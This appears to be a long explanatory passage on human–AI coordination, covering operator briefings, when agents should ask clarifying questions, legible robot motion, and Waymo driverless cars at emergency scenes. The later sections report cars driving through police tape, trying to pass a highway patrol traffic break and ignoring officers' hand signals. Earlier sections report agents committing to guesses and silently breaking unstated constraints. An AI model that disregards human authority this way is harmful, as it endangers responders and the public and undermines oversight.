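McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, then tested the program with people. They compared ten teams that had the synthetic pilot, ten that had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten whose pilot was an experimenter who knew the job. They measured overall mission performance, how efficiently teams dealt with each target, situation awareness (how well teams noticed and responded to changes), and what team members communicated to one another. Teams with the synthetic pilot performed as well on the mission as those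 with an inexperienced pilot, but dealt with targets less efficiently. Teams with the experimenter did better than both on the other measures. The program's high score with simple partners had evidently not shown how well it would coordinate with people.

*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, attributes such weaknesses to synthetic agents' failure to anticipate what teammates need, especially when something unexpected happens. If a tester notices this failure in an agent, it belongs in the briefing under default behaviour, because the operator can make up for it. For example, a developer who knows that the agent never asks whether other programs use a database column can mention the finance report without being asked.

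Telling people about an agent's limits may not be enough for them to coordinate well with it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, gave 30 teams one of three kinds of training before missions in which things went wrong. Each team included a researcher playing an autonomous agent. In coordination training, one team member exchanged information at the right moments so that the others would adopt the same timing. Trust training emphasised the agent's shortcomings, and a control group received neither.

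Johnson, Demir and colleagues measured the teams' communication, trust and performance. Coordination training was associated with better communication and better performance when conditions deteriorated. Trust training seemed to give people realistic expectations and keep their trust steady, but teams that received it performed no better than the control group. An earlier report by the same group, *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, found that teams with coordination training were more likely to overcome failures caused by the agent's limited understanding.

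Thirty teams is a small sample for comparing three kinds of training, and a person imitating an agent may be easier to work with than a real agent. The results still suggest that operators should practise sending the right information at the right time, and that they can do so with a human stand-in before the agent is available.

### What joint practice adds

Joint practice can change both the operator and the agent, whereas a briefing changes only the operator. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted cross-training, in which members of a human team temporarily take over each other's jobs, by having a person and a robot swap roles during training. The person showed the robot how they wanted its job done by doing it themselves, and could watch the robot attempt theirs. Cross-trained people spent less time waiting for the robot, and worked at the same time as it more often, than people who had trained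 it by rewarding or penalising its actions.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) discusses a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured learning with a robot improved people's understanding of the robot but not necessarily the team's performance.

A developer can get some of the benefit of cross-training with a single old fault. The developer fixes it by hand, gives the agent the finished change as an example, and then assigns it a similar fault. Differences between the two fixes show what the agent failed to pick up from the example. This takes longer than reading a briefing, but it is the only one of these preparations that gives the agent information about the developer.

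### A course for police and firefighters

Police officers can't rehearse with every driverless car they might meet. The Governors Highway Safety Association, a nonprofit that represents US state highway safety offices, has therefore produced a free online course with the driverless-taxi company Waymo. GHSA (2025) announced it in December 2025 for police, firefighters, ambulance crews and tow-truck operators. It has three modules:

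1. What the cars are, where they operate and how they respond to police and emergency operations.
2. How to approach a car and interact with it.
3. How to free passengers and disconnect the battery safely.

The course is self-paced, and participants who pass a quiz can download a certificate. It supplements the hands-on training that Waymo gives local emergency services before opening to the public in a city.

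An officer who has never taken the course can still get help at the scene. According to Smart Cities Dive, the cars have a QR code on their front windows for contacting Waymo, and emergency workers can also call a free hotline. Waymo's staff can confirm that the car will not move and explain how to disengage the system, cut the power or drive the car manually. The officer in effect gets a briefing when it is needed, but this takes longer than waving a car away from a closed road.

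An online course can reach far more people than in-person training, which matters because Waymo operated in 10 US cities at the time and planned to add 20 in 2026. But neither GHSA's announcement nor the Smart Cities Dive report gives any evidence that the course changes what people do at a scene, or includes how many have completed it. The quiz measures only what people remember shortly after the lessons. A better test would compare how quickly trained and untrained officers can secure or redirect a car in a staged emergency.

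### When the model changes

A briefing describes one version of an agent, so an update can make the briefing wrong. Stringham and colleagues found five failure patterns worth teaching when GPT-3.5 answered a set of school mathematics problems, but only one when the newer GPT-4o answered them. Someone who had learned the five would have spent time checking GPT-4o answers that no longer needed it.

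A new failure is more dangerous when it affects something the operator has learned to trust the agent to do. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the percentage of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose an update lets the payments agent fix 90 of the 100 old faults, up from 80. If it still fixes all of the original 80, its compatibility is 100%. If it fixes the other 20 but fails on 10 of the original 80, its compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%, and all its remaining errors are in places the developer may have stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues report that such an update can make the person and the AI perform worse together even though the AI has become more accurate.

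The briefing should therefore record the agent's version and the date of the test, and the team should keep the 100 faults to run again after each update. The most important faults are those that the old version fixed and the new one doesn't. Updates can also change the agent's default behaviour and the meaning of its signals. Rerunning old faults won't reveal these changes, so the developer should also repeat the quick checks, starting with the stop key. If the maker can update the agent without notice, the team should also run the tests on a regular schedule.

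## Deciding when the agent should ask and confirm

Some choices come up only after the developer has typed a request, however well the team prepares. Ordinary language helps with these choices because the developer can describe a goal, name a file or correct a mistake without first teaching the agent any signals.

### What ordinary language leaves open

Suppose the developer types "clean up the old refund records". The developer would rather archive the records than delete them but doesn't say so, because everyone on the team archives. "Old" could mean more than a year old or stored in an outdated format. If the agent replies "Sure, I'll clean those up", both may think they agree while having different records in mind.

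A false agreement can even outlast the task. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, had a language model play 44 different users, who asked agents to do things such as send an email or book a stay. In 800 runs that an automatic check counted as failures, the simulated users at first judged 56% of the tasks done. That fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. (Some of these users had asked for only a draft, so the agent was right to stop.)

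People close such gaps with grounding acts, which are conversational moves that establish or check common ground. An acknowledgement, such as "got it", shows that the listener received the message and believes they understand it. In a clarification request, the listener asks what the speaker meant. A repair corrects a misunderstanding, as when the developer types "I meant the test records, not the live ones".

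Aviation has a stricter routine called read-back. A controller clears a pilot to descend to 6,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude, and the controller listens for mistakes and corrects them. This catches misheard instructions, and it works well because aviation phrases have fixed meanings. An agent that repeats "clean up the old refund records" shows only that it received the words. A more useful reply would be, "I'll permanently delete the 412 refund records from before 2025." The developer can then see that the agent took "old" to mean before 2025 and that it plans to delete the records rather than archive them.

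### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asked about everything would save the developer little work. A simple rule is to ask when guessing would waste more time, on average, than the question would take. If *p* is the chance that the agent has misread the request, *L* is the time a misreading would waste and *c* is the time a question takes, the agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*.

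Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of misreading the request, and redoing the work would take 40 minutes. Guessing wastes 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes on average, while reading and answering a question takes the developer 3 minutes. Asking is better unless the chance of a misreading is below 3/40, or 7.5%.

The break-even chance depends on whose time is counted. If the agent can redo the work unattended, and the developer loses only 10 minutes noticing the mistake and explaining it, the break-even chance rises to 30%. The rule also assumes that the developer's answer resolves the agent's uncertainty. If only half of answers do, asking prevents half as much rework, and with 40 minutes at stake the break-even chance doubles to 15%.

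Irreversible harm changes the calculation far more. Even a 1% chance that the agent deletes payment records that would take 100 hours to reconstruct means an expected loss of one hour. If nobody could reconstruct the records, *L* would have no sensible value, and the limits in the role table should apply however confident the agent is.

That confidence may be wrong. An agent is well calibrated if it misreads about 5% of the requests for which it estimates a 5% chance of misreading. If it misreads 30% of them, it will skip questions that it should ask. The developer can roughly estimate the true rate by counting how often the agent solved the wrong problem in the trial on old faults.

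Applying the rule to each question separately also understates the burden of repeated questions. Twenty 3-minute questions take an hour, plus the time the developer needs to get back into other work. As with repeated approvals, the developer may stop reading them. The agent can group related questions and continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answers.

### How seldom language models asked

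Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared people's grounding acts with those of the models of the time. They took 100 conversations between people from each of emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message the supporter, teacher or persuader had written, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write a replacement. In both sets of messages, they counted acknowledgements, clarification requests and follow-up questions, which ask for more information about something the listener has already understood.

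GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain these acts. Requests for clarification appeared in 3.8% of the English teachers' messages and 0.6% of GPT-3.5's, and in none of GPT-3.5's messages in the other two settings.

Training was part of the cause. When the researchers trained a small open model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its grounding acts matched people's less and less well. In the training data, 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more made it ask too often. In emotional support conversations, the share of its messages with follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, compared with 27.9% for people, and it still tended to ask at different points than people did.

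A low rate of questions isn't necessarily a fault. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), chatbots and people playing the assistant in a comparison set both asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. But users corrected the assistant or reworded a request in about 23% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 7% with the human assistants, though differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap.

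### What newer tests show

Newer tests remove information from a task and check whether the agent asks for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) modified 300 programming and database tasks so that each had three to five gaps, such as a missing time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". A simulated colleague supplied the missing fact only if the agent's question targeted it. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask, it solved 39.3%, and the other three models tested did worse. On the programming tasks, all four models' scores fell from at least 67% to below 10%.

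These falls are larger than a developer should expect in ordinary work, because the researchers chose gaps that an agent could rarely fill by guessing, and missing one was enough to fail. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. But the October 2026 results in PersonaCUABench, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, suggest that asking good questions is still difficult. Only 24% of the 609 questions that nine models asked were about a requirement the user had left out.

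Requiring an agent to ask questions doesn't solve this problem. When Li, Cao and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, the share of simulated users' requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Many failures had other causes. In 60% of the cases where an agent did worse with a user's own wording than with the original instruction, it had acted on what the user asked for but still got something wrong.

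Agents are also worse at noticing some gaps in their instructions than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made goals, background information or constraints vague or missing in 48 tasks. It tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2 points, but they lowered compliance with the intended constraints by 73 points.

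The researchers then estimated that full answers to the questions the agents asked would have rescued some unfinished work but left most constraint violations in place. An agent tends to get stuck when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can break a rule it doesn't know about and still finish. The developer should therefore state important rules at the start instead of waiting for the agent to ask. How often agents asked also varied more between harnesses than between models, so a model that asks readily in one coding tool may not in another.

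Timing matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied the missing information themselves at different points in a task. In a set of short tasks using software tools, these were the average chances that at least one of three attempts would succeed:

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
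| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The samples were small, but an answer about the goal had clearly lost most of its value by 30% of the way through a task. When the researchers let models decide when to ask in a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

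### DeskCraft: asking compared with other ways of working together

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared asking with other kinds of collaboration. The benchmark has 538 tasks in 11 desktop applications, including programs for image design, video and audio editing, and 3D modelling. The agent works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. In 386 standard tasks, it receives the whole instruction at the start. These tasks range from single operations to jobs of more than 50 steps based on professional workflows.

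In the other 152 tasks, a simulated user sends further messages. Depending on the task, a message arrives after a set number of steps, when the agent reports that it has finished, or when the agent asks a question. A program then checks the result, and the task either succeeds or fails. The researchers assigned each interactive task to one main mode of collaboration:

| Mode | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
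|---|---|---|
| Progressive refinement | 50 | Add requirements that the user gives in stages |
| Clarification | 32 | Ask for missing information before acting |
| Requirement change | 25 | Adapt to new or changed requirements |
| Interruption | 21 | Replan after the user steps in midway |
| Correction | 17 | Revise a result using the user's feedback |
| Multi-step workflow | 7 | Continue through planned stages |

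Of the 18 agents tested, GPT-5.4 did best on the interactive tasks, completing 27.6% of them, compared with 31.6% of the standard tasks. Kimi-K2.6 was second, completing 25.7% of the interactive tasks and 33.8% of the standard ones. Both did best on corrections, where the user told them what to change, and worst on clarification. The agents rarely asked questions and usually committed to their first guess.

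The agents were allowed to ask questions. In tasks that depended on a question, Kimi was prompted to ask a precise one whenever the instruction was ambiguous or lacked details. The low score partly reflects the test design, because the user revealed the missing information only if the agent asked for it, whereas corrections arrived unprompted. The size of the difference is also uncertain, since there were 32 clarification tasks and 17 corrections. Still, a developer shouldn't take a new agent's silence to mean it has understood. A quick test is to give it a harmless task with one essential detail missing.

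### Training agents to ask

In preference training, raters usually judge one reply at a time, so an immediate answer tends to look more helpful than a clarifying question. Researchers including Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi have instead rated replies to ambiguous requests by simulating the turns that would follow for each thing the user might have meant. A question scores well if it leads to the right answer in every case, while a guess scores well only in the cases where it is right.

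Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues trained a separate program, without retraining the model that answers, to predict from the user's message alone whether the user would go on to correct, clarify or extend the exchange. If so, the program instructed the answering model to ask a suitable question. They tested this on real requests, only some of which called for a question. Models without this instruction responded appropriately 23% of the time on average, because they almost never asked. A small model with the added instructions reached 54%. However, the researchers had selected the test requests with similar prediction programs, which probably favoured their method.

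Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward based on the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

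The rewards for individual questions implicitly set a value on the user's time. Leaving aside the final reward, asking increases the expected reward when 0.3*q* > 0.1(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that a question is relevant. This holds whenever *q* is above 25%, so the model can gain by asking even if nearly three in four of its questions are useless. A busy developer would want a higher penalty for useless questions.

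### Structured questions, stated interpretations and joint plans

Most operators can't retrain an agent, but they can tell it to ask structured questions, which offer a few concrete options and a default. An agent might ask, "Archive or delete these 412 records? I'll leave them alone until you choose," and the operator can answer in one word.

People often answer an agent's questions poorly. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave AI models infrequent, low-quality feedback. Li, Cao and colleagues describe a study in which 451 people replaced simulated users. The people wrote less, were less polite and gave less complete information at the start than the simulated users had. Therefore, tests in which every relevant question gets a full and correct answer probably overstate the benefit of asking.

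Little evidence supports structured questions themselves. Lindley and colleagues observed a scientific team that adopted structured rounds of questions and shared specifications for its work with agents. These practices also helped team members understand one another, but a qualitative study of four people can't show how much time or rework the questions saved.

Another option is for the agent to state its interpretation and start work unless the developer objects. To compare this with guessing and asking, suppose that the statement takes half a minute to read, that the developer catches 80% of misreadings before the agent has wasted any work, and that the earlier figures of 40 minutes and 3 minutes still apply. These are the average costs in minutes:

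| Chance of a misreading | Guess silently | State interpretation and start | Ask and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 30% | 12 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 50% | 20 | 4.5 | 3 |

Stating an interpretation loses the least time on average across a wide middle range of misreading probabilities, but only if the developer reads it. If the developer catches just 40% of misreadings, the expected loss at a 30% chance of misreading rises to 7.7 minutes, and asking is clearly better. The agent should also wait for an explicit answer before doing anything irreversible.

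For a long task, a joint plan lets the developer check many of the agent's interpretations at once. It takes longer to read than a single question, and it can't include gaps that nobody has found. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The agent should therefore explore first, then propose a plan before it changes anything.

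In the payments migration, this means the agent first finds the payments that include fractions of a cent, then asks which rounding rule to use and shows how each option would change the totals. If it later finds a payment that the chosen rule doesn't cover, it should ask again.

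## Signalling intent and authority through actions

A developer can type a correction to a coding agent, but a police officer at a closed road usually has to direct a driverless car with a raised hand, a flare or a parked cruiser. The officer must then judge from the car's movement whether the signal worked. The most exact account of how people read intentions from movement comes from research on robot arms.

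### Legible and predictable motion

Suppose a robot arm is helping a person clear a table with two bottles close together. The person wants to know early which bottle the robot will take so they can reach for the other. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to conflate. Motion is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently during the movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

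Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result. In a diary they write out of habit, as their friends would expect.

Legibility and predictability conflict when more than one goal is plausible. If a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles, most people would expect its hand to move straight there, but the start of that movement looks much like a reach for the left-hand bottle. If the hand first swings out to the right, the movement is less predictable but more legible, because its goal is clear sooner.

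### Inferring a goal from part of a path

In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the observer expects the robot to move efficiently and asks how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal. With *S* as the starting point, *Q* as the hand's present position and *G* as a possible goal, the probability of each goal is

P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp[V(*S*, *G*) − C(path so far) − V(*Q*, *G*)].

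P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought goal *G* was before seeing the movement. C is the cost of the movement so far, and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from one point to another. The expression in square brackets is zero if the hand is on the best route to *G*, and more negative the bigger the detour. Dividing each result by the total for all goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

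In this worked example, the two bottles are 28 cm apart, each 50 cm from the robot's hand, and every 5 cm of travel adds a penalty of 1. The observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either bottle. The robot is reaching for the right-hand one and has moved its hand 12.5 cm. A straight path would put the hand 12 cm forward and 3.5 cm to the right, while an exaggerated path would put it 7.5 cm forward and 10 cm to the right.

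| Path | Cost so far | Remaining cost to right bottle | Remaining cost to left bottle | Probability of right bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.5 | 7.50 | 8.01 | 62% |
| Exaggerated | 2.5 | 8.14 | 9.42 | 78% |

From the start, the best route to either bottle has a cost of 10. For the straight path, the bracket is 10 − 2.5 − 7.50 = 0 for the right bottle and 10 − 2.5 − 8.01 = −0.51 for the left. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(−0.51) is 0.60, the probability of the right bottle is 1/1.60, or 62%. The straight path reaches 80% only when the hand is halfway to the bottle. The exaggerated path nearly reaches 80% after half that distance, and makes the whole reach only about 3 cm longer.

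The observer's prior expectations also affect how they interpret the motion. If the robot has usually taken the left bottle and the observer is initially 80% sure it will do so again, the exaggerated path raises the probability they assign to the right bottle only to 47%.

Dragan and Srinivasa score the legibility of a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early part. A program then adjusts the path to raise the score. The program exaggerates the movement without being explicitly programmed to, because exaggeration makes the true goal distinguishable from the others sooner.

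### What people inferred, and when exaggeration backfired

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two nearby objects, along either a straight or an exaggerated path. Some participants drew the path they expected before seeing the real one, then rated how well the two matched from 1 to 7. The straight path averaged 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object it was reaching for. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the exaggerated path averaged 6.75 and the straight path 5.73 (p = 0.019), while random guessing would have scored about 2.5.

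Both effects were small, with the choice of path explaining about 2% of the variation in scores. HERB was an exception, because people found its straight path no more predictable than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, which a designer can't assume for a machine people have never seen.

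To find out how much exaggeration helps, the researchers showed people seven versions of the dot's path, from straight to extreme, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a straight, moderate or extreme path. Those who saw the moderate path had the highest justified confidence about the goal. Those who saw the extreme path were much more likely to suspect that the dot was heading for neither object.

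The model can't represent this suspicion because it assumes the robot is pursuing one of the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path may depart from what people expect. Exaggeration can also cause other problems. With three objects in a row, swinging to either side on the way to the middle one suggests the wrong goal, so the straight path is best. Near an obstacle, the program may try to show which of two goals the hand is reaching for by bringing it closer to the obstacle than people expect.

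The order of an agent's actions can also reveal its plans. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) calls a plan "t-predictable" if a person who knows the overall goal can infer the remaining actions from the first *t*. For example, if a coding agent finishes editing one payment module and its tests before starting the next, the developer can anticipate what it will edit. If it makes scattered edits across all the modules, the developer has to wait or ask.

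Robots can also infer what people intend. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) had a robot infer a person's next goal from their movement and change its own plan to fit. The team performed better, and people preferred this robot to one that didn't adapt. A driverless car also needs to read an officer's movements, but an officer's gesture is often a command about what the car should do next, not a clue to where the officer is going.

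### Displays, lights and status messages

An agent can show its intention through a display or message, without taking a longer route to make its goal clear. As with an action, the signal is informative only if the agent would be less likely to give it when it intended something else.

Suppose a developer thinks a coding agent is equally likely to have finished or to be waiting for permission. If the agent prints "ready" in both situations, the probability that it is waiting stays at 50%. If it prints "ready" 90% of the time when waiting and 10% of the time when finished, a developer who knows this can be 90% sure that it is waiting. The developer can understand "Waiting for permission to change the database" without knowing the agent's habits. An icon that spins both while the agent works and while it waits doesn't help the developer tell which it is doing.

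Even a familiar signal can be unclear in an unusual situation. *Waymo Robotaxi Casually Cruises Through Felony Stop In Progress*, an article in Jalopnik, describes a driverless taxi that passed a pickup truck in Los Angeles while police had their guns drawn. The car slowed almost to a stop and briefly signalled right. It may have been trying to pull over, as a driver normally should for police, but the officers wanted it out of the line of fire and shouted at it to keep moving. A clearer turn signal would have shown the officers sooner that the car was about to do the wrong thing, but it wouldn't have helped the car interpret their instructions.

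### Four places where a signal can fail

A signal between a human and an AI agent works only if the receiver notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Believing a command includes accepting that the sender has the authority to give it. Encounters between emergency workers and driverless cars have failed at each of these steps.

In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told autonomous vehicle developers that it had documented several cases of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking responders or failing to recognise basic warnings. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones among these warnings. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge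 cases".

On November 20, 2026, a Phoenix officer strung police tape between a pole and a patrol car, in front of a stopped Waymo taxi. By Waymo's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the tape came loose and fell to the road, and the car inched forward, though FOX 10 itself says the car drove through the tape. The officer still considered the road closed, but the car apparently treated the fallen tape as an opening. Waymo says the car stopped when the officer stepped in front of it and signalled.

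At a San Francisco fire in February 2023, an officer shouted at a Waymo car to stay and lit a flare to keep it off the hoses. The officer also asked dispatch to find someone who could disable the car, adding "I don't trust this AI" (Cole, 2023, *'You Stay!'*). The car had been inching towards a hose, so the officer had little reason to believe it would stay still.

After a mass shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026, dispatchers told driverless-car companies to keep their vehicles away. A city council member said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* that the exclusion took about half an hour to take effect. The companies had received a message they could understand and had reason to believe, but it didn't keep cars away in time.

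When a self-driving car stays at a red light while an officer waves it through, the officer often can't tell why. The car may not have seen the officer, or it may have recognised the gesture but given the light priority. Better detection would address the first fault, while the second calls for a different rule about when an officer's signal overrides a light. A tester could distinguish the two by repeating the gesture where there is no traffic light. If the car then obeys, it was probably giving the light priority over the officer.

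A car could also display its interpretation of a gesture, much as a pilot reads back an instruction to air traffic control. If an outside display showed "Officer directing me left", the officer would know that the car had detected the gesture and could correct a misreading before the car moved. The display would have to change with the car's actual interpretation, because a permanent message such as "I obey police" would not show whether the car had detected this officer.

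### The traffic break of November 6, 2026

In a traffic break, police officers hold back traffic, using the position and speed of their patrol cars to signal drivers to stay behind. On November 6, 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars while officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be removed from the road.

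Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers used their vehicles to block the Waymo car, and that it then stayed back with the other traffic. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video, filmed from the first row of traffic, in which the car edges towards an opening and hesitates before a cruiser swerves into the gap. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, and it was unclear whether anyone was in the car.

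Nobody has publicly established why the car did this. It may have classed the patrol cars as slow vehicles it could pass, or identified them as police but misclassified the manoeuvre, perhaps as a roadside stop that other traffic should go around. Its hesitation is consistent with either explanation, or with a simple check for space. Waymo had not answered NBC Bay Area's questions when the station reported the incident.

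The car eventually complied, but this is little evidence that it recognised the officer's authority. Any car that avoids collisions would stop for a cruiser in the gap. The tactic works for that reason, but it requires officers to put their own vehicles in the way of a moving car.

In a separate incident the day before, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited both incidents when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. But the "imminent hazard" it described was the cars' repeated entry into construction zones, Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

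Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after several failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Recognising a closed lane and deferring to a moving patrol car are different tasks, so a fix for construction zones might not improve how the cars respond to traffic breaks.

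### Hand signals and slow calls

The most detailed public testimony on hand signals to driverless cars comes from a hearing in Austin on April 29, 2026, about the March shooting. Fire battalion chief Matt Holmes described four or five Waymo cars stopped at an intersection, with ambulances lining up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light cycled several times. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff, the Austin Chronicle reported. Police lieutenant William White said the department had seen since July 2023 that the cars had trouble following people directing traffic, and that they complied more with traffic signals than with officers.

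Another Waymo car had blocked an ambulance nearby. An officer appeared to speak to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove it away. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that the officer assisted (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). The head of the ambulance service said he did not believe the delay had affected any patient's outcome.

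Remote staff can resolve confusion that gestures can't, but only if an officer can reach them. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually, and reported that a Waymo car delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes. Such a failure is especially hard to handle because an event that stops many cars at once also overloads the phone line with calls.

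The City and County of San Francisco's presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) described eye contact, simple gestures and conversation on the spot as much faster than the driverless car companies' substitutes.

Waymo gives a more favourable account. In December 2024, it reported that it had trained more than 15,000 emergency workers from over 75 agencies, and that its cars responded to hand signals in real time. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Waymo says its service operates safely on city streets, with more than half a million trips a week, and that no collisions or injuries resulted when its cars entered construction zones on Route 101.

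These claims and the Austin testimony can all be true. A car can recognise a gesture on a test course but miss it at night in a crowd, when several officers are waving and a traffic light conflicts with their signals. The Phoenix officer was signalling a car to stop, which is easier than getting it to move, as the Austin responders tried to do, because a car should stop for anyone in the road. None of these accounts includes the number of gestures that cars obeyed and ignored, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. A good collision record doesn't provide one either, because a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

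Waymo's training, including its online course for emergency workers, mostly teaches people how to deal with its cars. Holmes said his department had also offered to help Waymo test the cars by setting up hoses and intersections and giving hand signals. Waymo had not accepted the offer, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. The company said it had since changed its exclusion zones for major events to match or exceed what the city requests.

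### California's formal channel

California has tried to give officers a way to direct driverless cars that doesn't depend on gestures. The state legislature passed the underlying law in 2024, the DMV adopted detailed rules on April 28, 2026, and the main requirements for emergency response took effect on July 1. The text of the law, as published by FindLaw, creates four ways to intervene:

| Channel | What the company must do | What the officer still has to do |
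|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Have a remote operator pick up within 30 seconds | Call, identify the car and explain what it should do |
| Voice link in the car | Connect the officer to a remote operator within 30 seconds | Get close enough to the car to use it |
| Manual override, in cars that have one | Give police and firefighters access and training | Leave other work to immobilise or move the car |
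| Emergency zone order | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | Deal with any cars that are still there |

The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs. This addresses two of the four steps particularly well, because a person on the phone can understand an instruction that no gesture could express, such as "back up, then take the alley", and the law gives the instruction authority.

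The law requires only that the company "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of a zone order, though summaries often suggest that the area will be empty by then. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its draft to match the law's wording after companies and others objected that the draft went further than the law. Cars already in the zone must leave, but there is no deadline for them to do so, and a car stuck behind a fire engine may not be able to leave at all.

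A company has up to 30 business days to give an agency the information needed to start sending orders, so a city should arrange this before an emergency. Each order must name a location and an initial duration, which makes orders better suited to a fixed site, such as a burning building, than to a line of patrol cars moving along a freeway. Because the law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action, an officer directing traffic after a concert would probably have to rely on hand signals.

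Officers can report a driverless car's traffic violation to its maker in a notice of noncompliance, which the maker must pass on to the DMV. The notice carries no set penalty, according to the Assembly's background paper, but the April rules let the DMV restrict where and when a company operates and how many cars it runs. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says a company whose cars violate an emergency zone may face such restrictions or a suspension.

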